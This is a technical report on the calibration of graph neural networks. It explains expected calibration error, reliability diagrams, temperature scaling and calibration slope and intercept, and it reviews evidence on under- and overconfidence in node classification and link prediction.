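# Miscalibration in graph neural networks: node classification and link prediction

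## Calibration, graph neural networks and the two prediction tasks

A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for graphs, which are sets of nodes connected by edges, such as papers connected by citations or people connected by friendships. It represents each node as a vector of numbers and updates this vector by repeatedly combining it with those of the node's neighbours. Two of its most common uses are node classification, which predicts the class of each unlabelled node (such as a paper's research field), and link prediction, which predicts whether an edge exists between two nodes. In both tasks, the network outputs a probability along with its answer. Miscalibration is a mismatch between these probabilities and how often the answers are correct.

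Miscalibration matters when someone acts on the predicted probability itself. A fraud investigator with time for ten cases needs only a ranking, but one deciding whether a case is worth opening needs to know whether cases scored at 80% turn out to be fraud about 80% of the time. GNNs are often miscalibrated in both tasks. As node classifiers they tend to be underconfident, and as link predictors they are often overconfident about either predicted links or predicted non-links and underconfident about the other.

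### Message passing

GNNs differ in detail, but most of them share one step, message passing, in which a node collects and combines its neighbours' representations. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) put at least eight earlier models into a common form built on this step. Each node v starts with its input features as its vector h_v; for a paper, these might record which words occur in it. Then every node does two things:

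1. It collects a message from each neighbour w and adds the messages up: m_v = Σ_w M(h_v, h_w, e_vw), where M is a learned function and e_vw holds any features of the edge.
2. It computes a new vector from its old one and that sum: h_v ← U(h_v, m_v), where U is also learned.

One such round is one layer of the network. After two layers a node's vector depends on nodes two edges away, and after three layers on nodes three edges away.

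Work on calibration most often uses the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016) introduced in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. In each layer, a node v adds its own vector to those of its neighbours, weighting the vector from node w by 1/√(d_v d_w), where d is a node's number of neighbours plus one. It then multiplies the result by a learned weight matrix and, except in the last layer, replaces negative entries with zero. If a node has three neighbours, each of which also has three neighbours, every d is 4 and every weight is 1/4, so the node averages its own vector with those of its neighbours.

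The calibration of GNNs is studied separately from that of other neural networks because the probability at one node depends on the features of the nodes around it, so the predictions in a graph are correlated. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022) argue in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* that a correction that treats every node alike ignores this structure.

### How each task produces a probability

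In node classification the last layer gives each node one raw score, a logit, for each of the K classes. The softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. With K classes, the confidence is at least 1/K. Kipf and Welling tested their GCN on Cora, a graph of 2,708 papers in seven classes with 5,429 citations between them. Training used the word features of every paper but only 20 labels per class, 140 in all. It adjusted the weights to lower the cross-entropy. For each labelled node, the cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class, and these values are summed over the labelled nodes.

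Link prediction needs a probability for a pair of nodes, so it adds a decoder to the GNN. The GNN, called the encoder, produces a vector for each node, and the decoder turns two vectors into one logit. *Variational Graph Auto-Encoders* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) uses the inner product of the two vectors, s = z_i · z_j, as the decoder, and the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) converts it to the probability of a link. An inner product of 1.5 gives 0.82, and one of −1.5 gives 0.18. Many later models use a learned decoder instead. *IN-N-OUT* (Nascimento, Mesquita and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form, in which a function that ignores the order of the nodes merges their two vectors and a small feed-forward network scores the merged vector.

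The model predicts a link when the probability is above 0.5, or equivalently when the logit is above zero. For a predicted non-link, the confidence is one minus the link probability, so the pair at 0.18 has confidence 0.82.

In link prediction, the examples come from the graph itself. Kipf and Welling removed 10% of the citations for testing and 5% for validation, and matched each set with an equal number of randomly chosen unconnected pairs. Choosing non-links in this way is called negative sampling, and it means the experimenter sets the base rate, the share of true links among the scored pairs. They then reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC) and average precision, which depend only on how the model ranks the pairs. Multiplying every logit by ten changes neither measure, but it moves a probability of 0.82 to 0.9999997. A high AUC is therefore not evidence that the probabilities are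 right.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example of the consequences of miscalibration. Two models that predict ten-year heart risk, tested on two million British patients, ranked people almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the one with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other selected 110.

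### Calibration, reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

A classifier is calibrated when, among its predictions with confidence c, a share c is right:

P(predicted class = true class | confidence = c) = c, for every c

*Are Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?* (Teixeira, Jalaian and Ribeiro, 2019) gives the example of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.7, of which 70 should be correct if the model is calibrated. If 80 are correct, the model is underconfident at that level, and if 60 are, it is overconfident. Calibration is separate from accuracy. As Teixeira and colleagues note, a classifier that guesses at random according to the class frequencies is perfectly calibrated, even though its predictions are useless.

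The condition above concerns only the predicted class, so it is called top-label calibration. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, contrast it with the stronger condition that every class's probability be right. A seven-class model could meet the top-label condition and still divide the remaining probability badly among the other six classes. Work on node classifiers generally uses only the top-label condition, as Hsu and colleagues and Teixeira and colleagues do.

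Cross-entropy is one of a family of losses that, with unlimited data, are minimized by a perfectly calibrated model. Minderer and colleagues point out that in practice overfitting and a poorly matched model break this guarantee. The guarantee also assumes far more data than 140 labelled papers.

Since few predictions share exactly the same confidence, anyone who wants to check calibration has to group them. A reliability diagram sorts predictions into bins by confidence and plots, for each bin, the share that is right against the average confidence. A calibrated model lies on the diagonal. Points above it mark underconfidence and points below it overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by bin size:

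ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

where B_m is the set of predictions in bin m and n is the total number. Suppose a model classifies 100 nodes. It gives 60 of them confidence 0.6 and gets 48 right, an accuracy of 0.8 and a gap of 0.2. It gives the other 40 confidence 0.9 and gets 38 right, an accuracy of 0.95 and a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Accuracy exceeds confidence in both bins, so all of it is underconfidence.

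The absolute value in the ECE formula removes the sign of each gap. If the model had got 24 of the 60 and 34 of the 40 right, the gaps would be the same size in the other direction and the ECE would again be 0.14, this time entirely from overconfidence. ECE alone therefore can't show the direction of errors, which is the subject of this report.

ECE also depends on how predictions are binned. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that changing the number of bins can change the score, and practice varies, from the 15 equal-width bins of Hsu and colleagues to the 100 equally filled bins of Minderer and colleagues. ECE can also be low when a model's confident predictions are poorly calibrated. Teixeira and colleagues trained a GCN on part of the Friendster social network, a four-class task on which it reached only 35% accuracy. Its ECE was 4.4%,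 but the error was 17.2% when they counted only predictions with confidence above 50%. Most predictions had confidence close to chance, where confidence and accuracy nearly agree, and these outweighed the few confident ones in the overall score.

### Temperature scaling

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) brought much of this apparatus to deep learning in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, where they found that the image classifiers of the day were overconfident. One 110-layer network that sorted small images into 100 classes had an ECE of 16.5%. Guo and colleagues attributed the problem partly to capacity, because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can still lower the cross-entropy by raising its confidence. Four years later, Minderer and colleagues showed that newer image models, especially those without convolutions, were both more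 accurate and well calibrated. Overconfidence was a trait of one generation of networks, and there was little reason to assume that GNNs would share it.

The remedy that Guo and colleagues proposed has lasted better. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67 at T = 1. At T = 0.5 they become 4, 2 and 0, and the confidence rises to 0.87. At T = 2 it falls to 0.51. The scaling preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted class stays the same. To choose T, one freezes the network and minimises the cross-entropy on held-out labels, which takes a fraction of a second.

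On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method that applies a full linear map to the logits, raised it from 16.5% to 25.5%. With 100 classes, that map has 10,100 parameters, and Guo and colleagues had 5,000 held-out images to fit them on. The scarcity of held-out labels is, if anything, a worse problem on graphs such as Cora.

A single temperature T makes every prediction more confident when T is below 1 and less confident when T is above 1, so it cannot correct a model that is underconfident in some predictions and overconfident in others.

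### Two ways to plot a link predictor

A reliability diagram for link prediction can show the predicted link probability, from 0 to 1, on the horizontal axis and the share of pairs that are links on the vertical axis. It can also show confidence in the predicted label on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis, as in node classification. With two classes, this confidence is never below 0.5, so the second kind of diagram fills only the right half of the horizontal axis, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) illustrates.

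The same error looks different when plotted by link probability and by confidence in the predicted label. Suppose a model gives 100 node pairs a link probability of 0.7, and 60 of them are links. It gives another 100 pairs a probability of 0.3, and 20 of them are links. Plotted by link probability, both points lie 0.1 below the diagonal, so the model overestimates the probability of a link in both groups. Plotted by confidence, the pairs at 0.7 are predicted links with confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.6, which is overconfidence. The pairs at 0.3 are predicted non-links with confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.8, which is underconfidence. For predicted non-links, switching to confidence replaces both the probability and the observed frequency with one minus their values, so a point below the diagonal moves above it.

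The choice also affects ECE. Nascimento and colleagues use the binary form, which bins pairs by link probability and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of links. In the example, this gives an ECE of 0.10. The top-label form puts all 200 pairs into one bin at confidence 0.7. Of these, 60 + 80 = 140 are classified correctly, an accuracy of 0.7, so the two errors cancel and the ECE is exactly zero. If the bins have equal width and none straddles 0.5, pooling can cancel errors but not add to them, so the top-label ECE is never larger than the binary ECE.

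The word "overconfident" is also used in two ways. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (2021) calls a binary model locally over- or underconfident based on its scores for the positive class. A model that gives too high a link probability to a predicted non-link is overconfident in that sense, but underconfident by the definition of confidence used for nodes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, advises readers to check the axis labels of any binary reliability diagram, and the same caution applies to the word "overconfident". Here it always refers to confidence in the predicted label.

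### Calibration slope and intercept

For a link predictor, two numbers describe the direction of error better than one ECE. They come from medical statistics, and they relate the logit the model gives to the logit it should have given:

true logit = a × model logit + b

The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of its odds. The calibration slope a measures an error of scale in the model's logits, and the calibration intercept b measures a constant shift. A calibrated model has a = 1 and b = 0. The true logit is unobserved, so one estimates a and b by a logistic regression of the outcomes (1 for a link, 0 for a non-link) on the model's logits.

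The table shows how an error in one of the two numbers affects a pair with a model probability of 0.75 and a pair with 0.25. Both predictions have confidence 0.75. The shift of 1.10 is ln 3, so it multiplies or divides the odds by three.

| Slope a | Intercept b | True frequency at 0.75 | True frequency at 0.25 | Predicted link | Predicted non-link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | underconfident | underconfident |
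| 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.37 | overconfident | overconfident |
| 1 | −1.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | overconfident | underconfident |
| 1 | +1.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | underconfident | overconfident |

With no shift, a slope above 1 means the model is underconfident everywhere, since the true probabilities lie further from 0.5 than its predictions, and a slope below 1 means it is overconfident everywhere. Plotted by link probability, the underconfident model's curve is S-shaped, below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes the same curve as underconfident at high probabilities and overconfident at low ones, again using the terms for the probability of the positive class.

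A negative intercept means that the model overestimates the probability of links. Its whole curve lies below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident when it predicts a link and underconfident when it predicts a non-link. A positive intercept means the reverse.

Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, measured both kinds of error in simulated patients whose true risk was known. A penalised logistic regression, developed on 200 patients of whom about 10% had the event, had a median slope between 0.72 and 0.75, so its predicted risks were too extreme. A pretrained network called TabICLv2, given 3,000 patients and an event rate of 3%, had a median intercept between 0.25 and 0.30, which means it put the average risk at roughly 2.3%, about a fifth too low.

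The slope and intercept also determine which correction can work. Platt scaling, an older method that Guo and colleagues describe, replaces σ(s) with σ(as + b), so the fitted slope and intercept are the correction. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and T = 1/a, so a slope of 2 corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. No temperature can correct a constant shift, because dividing a logit by a positive number never moves it across zero. The model in the third row of the table gives 0.75 to pairs that are links half the time, and 0.25 to pairs that are links a tenth of the time. Raising T improves calibration for the predicted links but worsens it for the predicted non-links.

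The slope and intercept can both be off. Van Calster and colleagues cite a heart disease model that had a slope of 0.63 and an intercept of −1.04 when other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, which means its predicted risks were too extreme and too high. In such cases, whether a prediction is overconfident or underconfident can depend on its probability. With a = 2 and b = −1.10, a model probability of 0.75 is correct. Predicted links below that level are overconfident (0.60 should be 0.43), those above it are underconfident (0.90 should be 0.96), and all predicted non-links are underconfident.

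Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model's calibration curve can deviate from the diagonal even when the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, because a straight line fitted to the logits averages over any bends. The slope and intercept should therefore be reported with a reliability diagram.

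## How the confidence of node classifiers compares with their accuracy

Researchers measured the size of node classifiers' calibration errors before they established whether the classifiers were overconfident or underconfident. In 2019 Teixeira and colleagues, who knew of no earlier work on calibration in GNNs, trained three kinds of network on several graphs. These were the GCN, the graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and the graph isomorphism network (GIN), which sums the neighbours' vectors. On PubMed, a citation network with three classes, all three had accuracies of about 87% and ECEs between 4.1% and 5.1%. On CiteSeer, another citation network, with six classes, the ECE was 23.5% for the GCN and 29.9% for the GAT, although both classified about three-quarters of the nodes correctly. The GIN was less accurate, at 62.9%, but its ECE was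 only 5.7%.

Teixeira and colleagues concluded that GNNs are reasonably calibrated on some graphs and badly miscalibrated on others, but they made no general claim about whether GNNs are overconfident or underconfident. ECE alone does not distinguish the two, but ECE and accuracy together sometimes do. If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, which cannot exceed its error rate because confidence cannot exceed 100%. The GAT on CiteSeer had an error rate of 26.4% and an ECE of 29.9%, so it was underconfident in at least one bin.

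On Friendster, the hardest of Teixeira and colleagues' tasks, the GAT's rare predictions with confidence above 50% were overconfident, with a calibration error of 35.5%. Fitting a temperature lowered the GAT's overall ECE from 6.5% to 3.6% but raised the error of these confident predictions slightly, to 36.5%, because the many near-chance predictions dominated the fit. One class contains 60% of the Friendster nodes, so Teixeira and colleagues weighted the training loss to give every class equal influence. The GCN's ECE was 4.4% with the same weights at test time and 11.0% without them.

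### Underconfidence on the standard graphs

The claim that GNNs tend to be underconfident comes from a 2021 paper by Wang, Liu, Shi and Yang, which introduced a calibration method called CaGCN. Hsu and colleagues report that Wang's team observed this tendency in GNNs and overconfidence in most other classifiers. Hsu and colleagues tested the observation with GCNs and GATs on seven graphs: the citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed; two Amazon graphs of products that customers buy together (Computers and Photo); and two graphs of researchers who write papers together (Coauthor CS and Coauthor Physics). For comparison, they trained a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

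In reliability diagrams, the GCN was underconfident on six of the seven graphs and well calibrated on the other, Coauthor Physics. The image classifier was overconfident. Hsu and colleagues drew similar conclusions from the GAT results.

Two later papers measured ECE on the same graphs under different conditions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024; a different Wang from the 2021 paper), in *Moderate Message Passing Improves Calibration*, trained two-layer networks with 20 labels per class. They took their GCN and GAT settings from the CaGCN paper, so their figures suggest how miscalibrated that paper's base models were. Tae, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *HoTS*, trained on 20% of the nodes in each graph and pooled the results for GCNs and GATs. Hsu and colleagues used 15% of the nodes as labelled data for both training and calibration, and averaged over 75 runs. The table gives the ECE before any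 correction, in per cent.

| Graph | Hsu and colleagues, GCN | Hsu and colleagues, GAT | Wang and colleagues, GCN | Wang and colleagues, GAT | Tae and colleagues, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.0 | 23.3 | 13.5 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| CiteSeer | 10.7 | 22.9 | 12.5 | 15.3 | 18.6 |
| PubMed | 7.2 | 12.3 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 12.2 |
| CoraFull | 6.5 | 4.7 | 19.9 | 21.2 | 32.9 |
| Computers | 3.0 | 1.9 | – | – | 5.9 |
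| Photo | 2.2 | 2.0 | – | – | 4.3 |
| Coauthor CS | 1.7 | 1.4 | – | – | 2.7 |
| Coauthor Physics | 0.5 | 0.5 | – | – | 1.2 |

In all three sets of measurements, the largest errors were on citation networks. Errors were much smaller on the Amazon and Coauthor graphs, which two of the sets include. The error on a single graph can also vary widely, from 4.7% to 32.9% on CoraFull, a larger version of Cora. Training settings differ between the papers and sometimes within them. On CoraFull, for example, Wang and colleagues used a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.03, six times the value they used on the other three citation networks.

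Tae and colleagues report the size of the calibration error, but not whether the classifiers are overconfident or underconfident. A single temperature cannot correct both, so it removes most of the error only if most of the error is in one direction. In their results, it cut the ECE from 19.6% to 3.1% on Cora and from 32.9% to 2.8% on CoraFull. Together with the reliability diagrams of Hsu and colleagues, these reductions make widespread underconfidence the most likely explanation for the error on the citation networks.

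### Which nodes have the largest errors

Underconfidence is the first of five factors that Hsu and colleagues connect with the calibration of GNNs. The other four, including the spread of predictive entropy, concern differences between nodes. A prediction's entropy, −Σ_k p_k ln p_k, is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. The maximum for Cora's seven classes is 1.95. The entropies of the GCN's predictions were more spread out than those of the image classifier, which Hsu and colleagues took as a sign that nodes play different roles in a graph.

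For the remaining three factors, they needed a calibration error for each node, so they sorted all predictions into confidence bins and gave each node the error of its bin. If the predictions in a bin have an average confidence of 0.65 and 80% of them are right, every node in the bin has an error of 0.15.

A node's distance to the training nodes is the number of edges between it and the nearest node whose label the network saw in training. Training nodes, at distance zero, and their direct neighbours tended to have smaller errors than nodes further away.

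Relative confidence is a node's confidence minus the average confidence of its neighbours. A node with confidence 0.6 whose neighbours average 0.8 has a relative confidence of −0.2. Nodes that were less confident than their neighbours tended to have larger calibration errors.

The last factor is agreement with neighbours, which Hsu and colleagues measured as ln((n_a + 1)/(n_d + 1)), where n_a is the number of neighbours whose predicted label matches the node's and n_d is the number whose predicted label differs. For a node with four neighbours, the value is ln 5, or 1.61, if all four agree, 0 if two agree, and −0.69 if only one agrees. Calibration errors were much smaller for nodes whose neighbours strongly agreed with them. This measure differs from local homophily, which uses true classes rather than predicted ones.

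Hsu and colleagues assigned each node an error based only on its confidence, so two nodes with confidence 0.7 always get the same error, however different their neighbourhoods are. These three results therefore show that nodes with agreeing neighbours tend to have confidences at which the network as a whole is well calibrated. They do not show whether, of two nodes with the same confidence, the one with agreeing neighbours is more likely to be right.

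Tae and colleagues sorted test nodes by confidence and, within each bin, compared the accuracy of nodes with high and low local homophily. The high-homophily nodes were more accurate on most graphs. The difference was pronounced on homophilic and large graphs, but results were mixed on graphs with low homophily. So the same confidence can correspond to different accuracies in different parts of a graph. The comparison probably overstates how much of this difference a calibration method could correct, because local homophily depends on the node's own true class. A GCN averages over neighbours, so it will often misclassify a node surrounded by members of another class, and the node's true class is unknown at prediction time.

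### Depth and the number of labels

Wang and colleagues used the two-layer networks from the CaGCN paper. When they added a third layer to the GCN, still with 20 labels per class, its average confidence was sometimes higher than its accuracy. Their reliability diagrams compare two-layer and three-layer GCNs on CiteSeer and PubMed. They also trained two-layer GCNs and GATs with 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 labels per class on Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed, and found that confidence rose with the number of labels. They attribute both effects to how much information a node collects from its neighbours.

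The ECEs of their GCNs, in per cent, show how depth and labels changed the size of the error:

| Graph | Two layers, 20 labels per class | Two layers, 60 labels per class | Three layers, 20 labels per class | Three layers, 60 labels per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.5 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| CiteSeer | 12.5 | 8.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| PubMed | 5.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| CoraFull | 19.9 | 23.4 | 7.7 | 5.7 |

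With 20 labels per class, adding a third layer cut ECE by more than half on Cora and CoraFull. Wang and colleagues describe the three-layer networks as balanced, with some predictions overconfident and others underconfident. On PubMed, ECE fell only from 5.9% to 5.8%, so anyone who looked only at ECE would conclude that the third layer had no effect there.

The evidence that more labels produce overconfidence is weaker. Higher confidence improves the calibration of an underconfident network unless accuracy rises at least as fast, and the two-layer GCN's ECE fell between 20 and 60 labels per class on three of the four graphs. On CoraFull it rose, as did the GAT's, from 21.2% to 25.0%. The GAT's ECE also rose on PubMed, from 8.4% to 9.9%, even though its confidence increased. Either accuracy grew faster than confidence or some predictions became overconfident, and ECE cannot distinguish the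 two. Results from different papers also show that more labels do not guarantee a small ECE. Tae and colleagues trained on 20% of Cora, about 540 nodes, while Wang and colleagues used at most 420. Tae and colleagues reported a pooled ECE of 19.6%, roughly twice the 9.4% that Wang and colleagues found for the GCN.

### Graphs with low homophily

Much of the evidence for underconfidence comes from Cora and the other graphs in the first table, which are homophilic. *Uncertainty Estimation for Heterophilic Graphs Through the Lens of Information Theory* (Fuchsgruber, Wollschläger et al., 2025) reports the ECE of 11 GNNs on four graphs with low homophily and two with high homophily, averaged over ten data splits with ten training runs each. Its GCN has extra layers that transform each node's features, so it is larger than Kipf and Welling's original. In the table, homophily is the share of edges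 that connect nodes of the same class, and the other figures are percentages.

| Graph | Homophily | GCN accuracy | GCN ECE | Lowest and highest ECE of the 11 GNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Empire | 0.05 | 62.7 | 7.0 | 3.6 to 23.3 |
| Squirrel | 0.21 | 41.6 | 6.0 | 6.0 to 29.6 |
| Chameleon | 0.24 | 41.6 | 29.3 | 8.4 to 44.1 |
| Amazon Ratings | 0.38 | 50.1 | 19.0 | 3.1 to 43.4 |
| CoraML | 0.79 | 78.7 | 14.8 | 5.9 to 31.8 |
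| PubMed | 0.80 | 85.8 | 5.2 | 1.7 to 11.9 |

Low homophily does not by itself mean a large calibration error. The GCN's ECE was smaller on Roman Empire, where only 5% of edges connect nodes of the same class, than on CoraML. The choice of network often affects calibration more than the graph does. On Amazon Ratings, the ECE was 3.1% for a Bayesian GCN, which treats its weights as random, and 43.4% for a recent attention-based network.

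Fuchsgruber and colleagues do not report whether these errors come from overconfidence or underconfidence, but in two cases at least some predictions must have been overconfident. Chameleon has five classes, so a model's confidence is never below 20%. The GCN's accuracy there was 41.6%, so underconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 21.6%, but its ECE was 29.3%. Amazon Ratings also has five classes, and their GAT's accuracy there was 51.0%. Underconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 31%, but the GAT's ECE was 36.5%.

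Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, reports the gap between confidence and accuracy as a signed number, negative when a model is underconfident and positive when it is overconfident. The models are logistic regressions on node features averaged over neighbourhoods of several sizes, a simple relative of the GCN. One experiment added increasing amounts of noise to the features. At the start, the gap was −0.07 on Roman Empire, which has very low homophily, and +0.07 on Minesweeper, a two-class graph with higher homophily, in which 68% of edges connect nodes of the same class. Under the strongest noise, the gap on Roman Empire reached +0.57, which contradicts Bahi's statement that the gap never changes sign as noise increases.

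The effect of temperature scaling in Tae and colleagues' results also varies across low-homophily graphs. On Roman Empire, a single temperature reduced the ECE from 12.3% to 2.6%, which suggests that the calibration errors were mostly in one direction and fits the underconfidence Bahi measured on the same graph. On Chameleon, it left the ECE at about 11.5%. On Texas, Cornell and Wisconsin, it lowered the ECE by less than half a percentage point from around 20%. These three are small graphs of university web pages, so the cause could be calibration errors in both directions or too few labels to fit the temperature.

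Bahi describes GNNs as often underconfident when the test data resemble the training data. This is true of shallow GCNs and GATs on homophilic citation networks. On graphs with low homophily, GNNs have been measured as both overconfident and underconfident.

### Pairs of labels along edges

All the measurements so far evaluate one node at a time. *A Graph Is More Than Its Nodes* (Hsu, Shen and Cremers, 2022) evaluates pairs of connected test nodes. For each edge, the confidence is the probability the model gives to the most likely pair of class labels, and the prediction counts as right only if both labels are right. GCNs and GATs classify each node separately, so their confidence in a pair is the product of their confidences in the two nodes. The edgewise ECE is the ECE of these pair predictions.

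Edgewise ECE evaluates whether a node classifier is calibrated when it predicts the classes at both ends of a known edge. It leaves out unconnected pairs, so it does not measure calibration for link prediction, where the model must give the right probability to the existence of a link.

One of their examples shows why calibrated nodes do not guarantee calibrated pairs. Suppose a model classifies three nodes with confidence 2/3 each and gets two of them right, so its nodewise ECE is zero. Each pair has confidence 4/9. If the nodes form a chain and the two correct ones are neighbours, one of the two edges has both labels right, so accuracy is 1/2 and the pairs are underconfident by 1/18. Adding an edge between the ends of the chain turns it into a cycle, where one edge in three has both labels right and the same predictions are overconfident by 1/9.

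In one study, the GCN's ECE on Cora was 12.5% for nodes and 16.6% for edges. On PubMed it was 7.2% for nodes and only 3.3% for edges. Measured separately, however, the PubMed ECE was 12.6% for edges whose two ends truly belong to the same class and 38.3% for edges between classes. Across the study's experiments, predictions tended to be underconfident for edges within a class and overconfident for edges between classes, so the two errors can partly cancel in the combined score.

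Some of this contrast would appear even in a well-calibrated model, because the split depends on the true labels. If an edge joins nodes of different classes, a model that predicts the same class for both must be wrong about at least one, whatever its confidence. Such predictions are common on homophilic graphs, so predictions for edges between classes will tend to look overconfident and those for edges within a class underconfident. The split still helps compare models. The Graph Markov Neural Network, which models the labels of connected nodes jointly, reduced the error on PubMed's within-class edges from the GCN's 12.6% to 2.6%, but its error on the edges between classes was 62.3%.

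## Why node classifiers are underconfident and what reverses it

Hsu and colleagues found that GCNs were underconfident on most graphs, while an image classifier was overconfident, so the cause probably lies in what a graph adds to a classifier. The usual explanation is that accuracy rises more than confidence does. When most of a node's neighbours share its class, averaging over them gives the network more evidence than the node's own features do, which raises accuracy. Confidence would rise as well if the logits grew enough, but they do not in a small network trained briefly with weight decay and few labels.

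The first step follows from a calculation in a simple random-graph model. The second is supported by a few experiments and a theorem about weight decay, but it remains a conjecture for the networks people train. The random-graph calculation also explains how underconfidence can turn into overconfidence when the neighbours provide less evidence than the logits imply.

### How much evidence neighbours add

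In the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), every node belongs to one of K equally likely classes. Two nodes share an edge with one probability if they belong to the same class and with another if they don't. A node's features are the mean vector of its class plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction. Tae and colleagues also assume that the class means are equally far apart, so they all lie at the same distance, ρ₀, from their common centre. Because the model specifies every probability, one can calculate how confident a classifier should be.

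Take a one-layer GCN in which each node averages its own features with those of its d neighbours, and measure all vectors from the common centre. The node contributes its class mean plus noise, and a neighbour of the same class contributes the same mean. Neighbours from the other classes pull the other way. The K means add up to zero, so the average of the other K − 1 means points away from the node's own class mean, at 1/(K − 1) of its length. If a share h of the neighbours has the node's class and the rest spread evenly over the other classes, the average neighbour contributes h̃ times the node's class mean, where

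h̃ = (Kh − 1)/(K − 1)

This normalised homophily is 1 when every neighbour has the node's class, 0 when that class is as common among the neighbours as expected by chance, and negative when it is rarer.

Together, the node and its d neighbours contribute 1 + d·h̃ copies of the class mean. Their combined noise grows only by a factor of √(d + 1), because independent errors partly cancel. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore (1 + d·h̃)/√(d + 1) times that of the node's own features.

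Suppose there are two classes, four neighbours per node, and ρ₀ = σ, so that 84% of nodes can be classified correctly from their own features alone. At a homophily of 0.9, h̃ is 0.8, averaging makes the signal 4.2/√5 = 1.9 times as strong relative to the noise, and accuracy rises to 97%. At 0.5, the neighbours add noise and no signal, and accuracy falls to 67%. In this example, averaging helps only when homophily is above about 0.65.

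### The temperature each node needs

To see what confidence a node deserves, Tae and colleagues give it one score per class, the component of its averaged vector in the direction of that class's mean. They call these class-template scores. For a node of class c, the averaged vector is Gaussian, centred on (1 + d·h̃)/(d + 1) times the class mean, with variance σ²/(d + 1). Bayes' rule compares how likely the observed vector is under each class. Terms that are the same for every class cancel, as does d + 1, and the correct probabilities are the softmax of the scores multiplied by (1 + d·h̃)ρ₀/σ². The right temperature, which Tae and colleagues call the Bayes temperature, is one over that multiplier:

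T = σ² / ((1 + d·h̃)ρ₀)

A node with more neighbours of its own class needs a lower temperature, and so higher confidence for the same scores. The table shows this for two classes and four neighbours, with ρ₀ = σ = 1. The fourth column gives the true probability of the higher-scoring class when the two scores are 0.3 and −0.3. The last column gives the accuracy over all nodes with that row's homophily.

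| Homophily | 1 + d·h̃ | Bayes temperature | True probability of the higher-scoring class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.93 | 97% |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 0.38 | 0.83 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 67% |
| 0.2 | −1.4 | none | 0.30 | 27% |

The node with homophily 0.5 needs a temperature 4.2 times as high as the node with homophily 0.9. At 0.2, most neighbours belong to the other class, so the averaged vector leans towards that class and the class with the lower score is the more likely one. No positive temperature can correct this, because it changes the confidence but not which class scores highest. With four neighbours and two classes, the signal disappears at a homophily of 0.375 and reverses below it.

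A network that multiplies all scores by the same number, say 2.5, turns scores of 0.3 and −0.3 into a confidence of 0.82 at every node. The correct confidence is 0.93 for the node with homophily 0.9, so the network is underconfident there, and 0.65 for the node with homophily 0.5, so it is overconfident there. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) observed this pattern in trained networks on citation graphs in *On Calibration of Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification*. They grouped nodes by the share of neighbours with the same true class. Average confidence rose with that share, but too little, so groups with a high share were underconfident and groups with a low share were overconfident.

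Tae and colleagues compared homophily with other properties of a node's surroundings on 18 benchmark graphs. They measured how strongly each property correlated with a GCN's prediction being correct, among nodes of similar confidence and degree. The average correlation was 0.28 for normalised homophily. It stayed within 0.06 of zero for the clustering coefficient (how often a node's neighbours are linked to each other), PageRank and a measure of curvature. Homophily had an advantage because it uses the node's true class.

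The law is exact only under strong assumptions: the network has one linear layer, the classes are equally common, and every node has the same number of neighbours, in exactly the expected class proportions. A real node with four neighbours, for example, cannot have a homophily of 0.9. Most importantly, the temperature applies to class-template scores, which are computed from the true class means, whereas a trained network produces learned logits. Tae and colleagues present the law as motivation for their calibration method, HoTS, not as an exact rule for real graphs.

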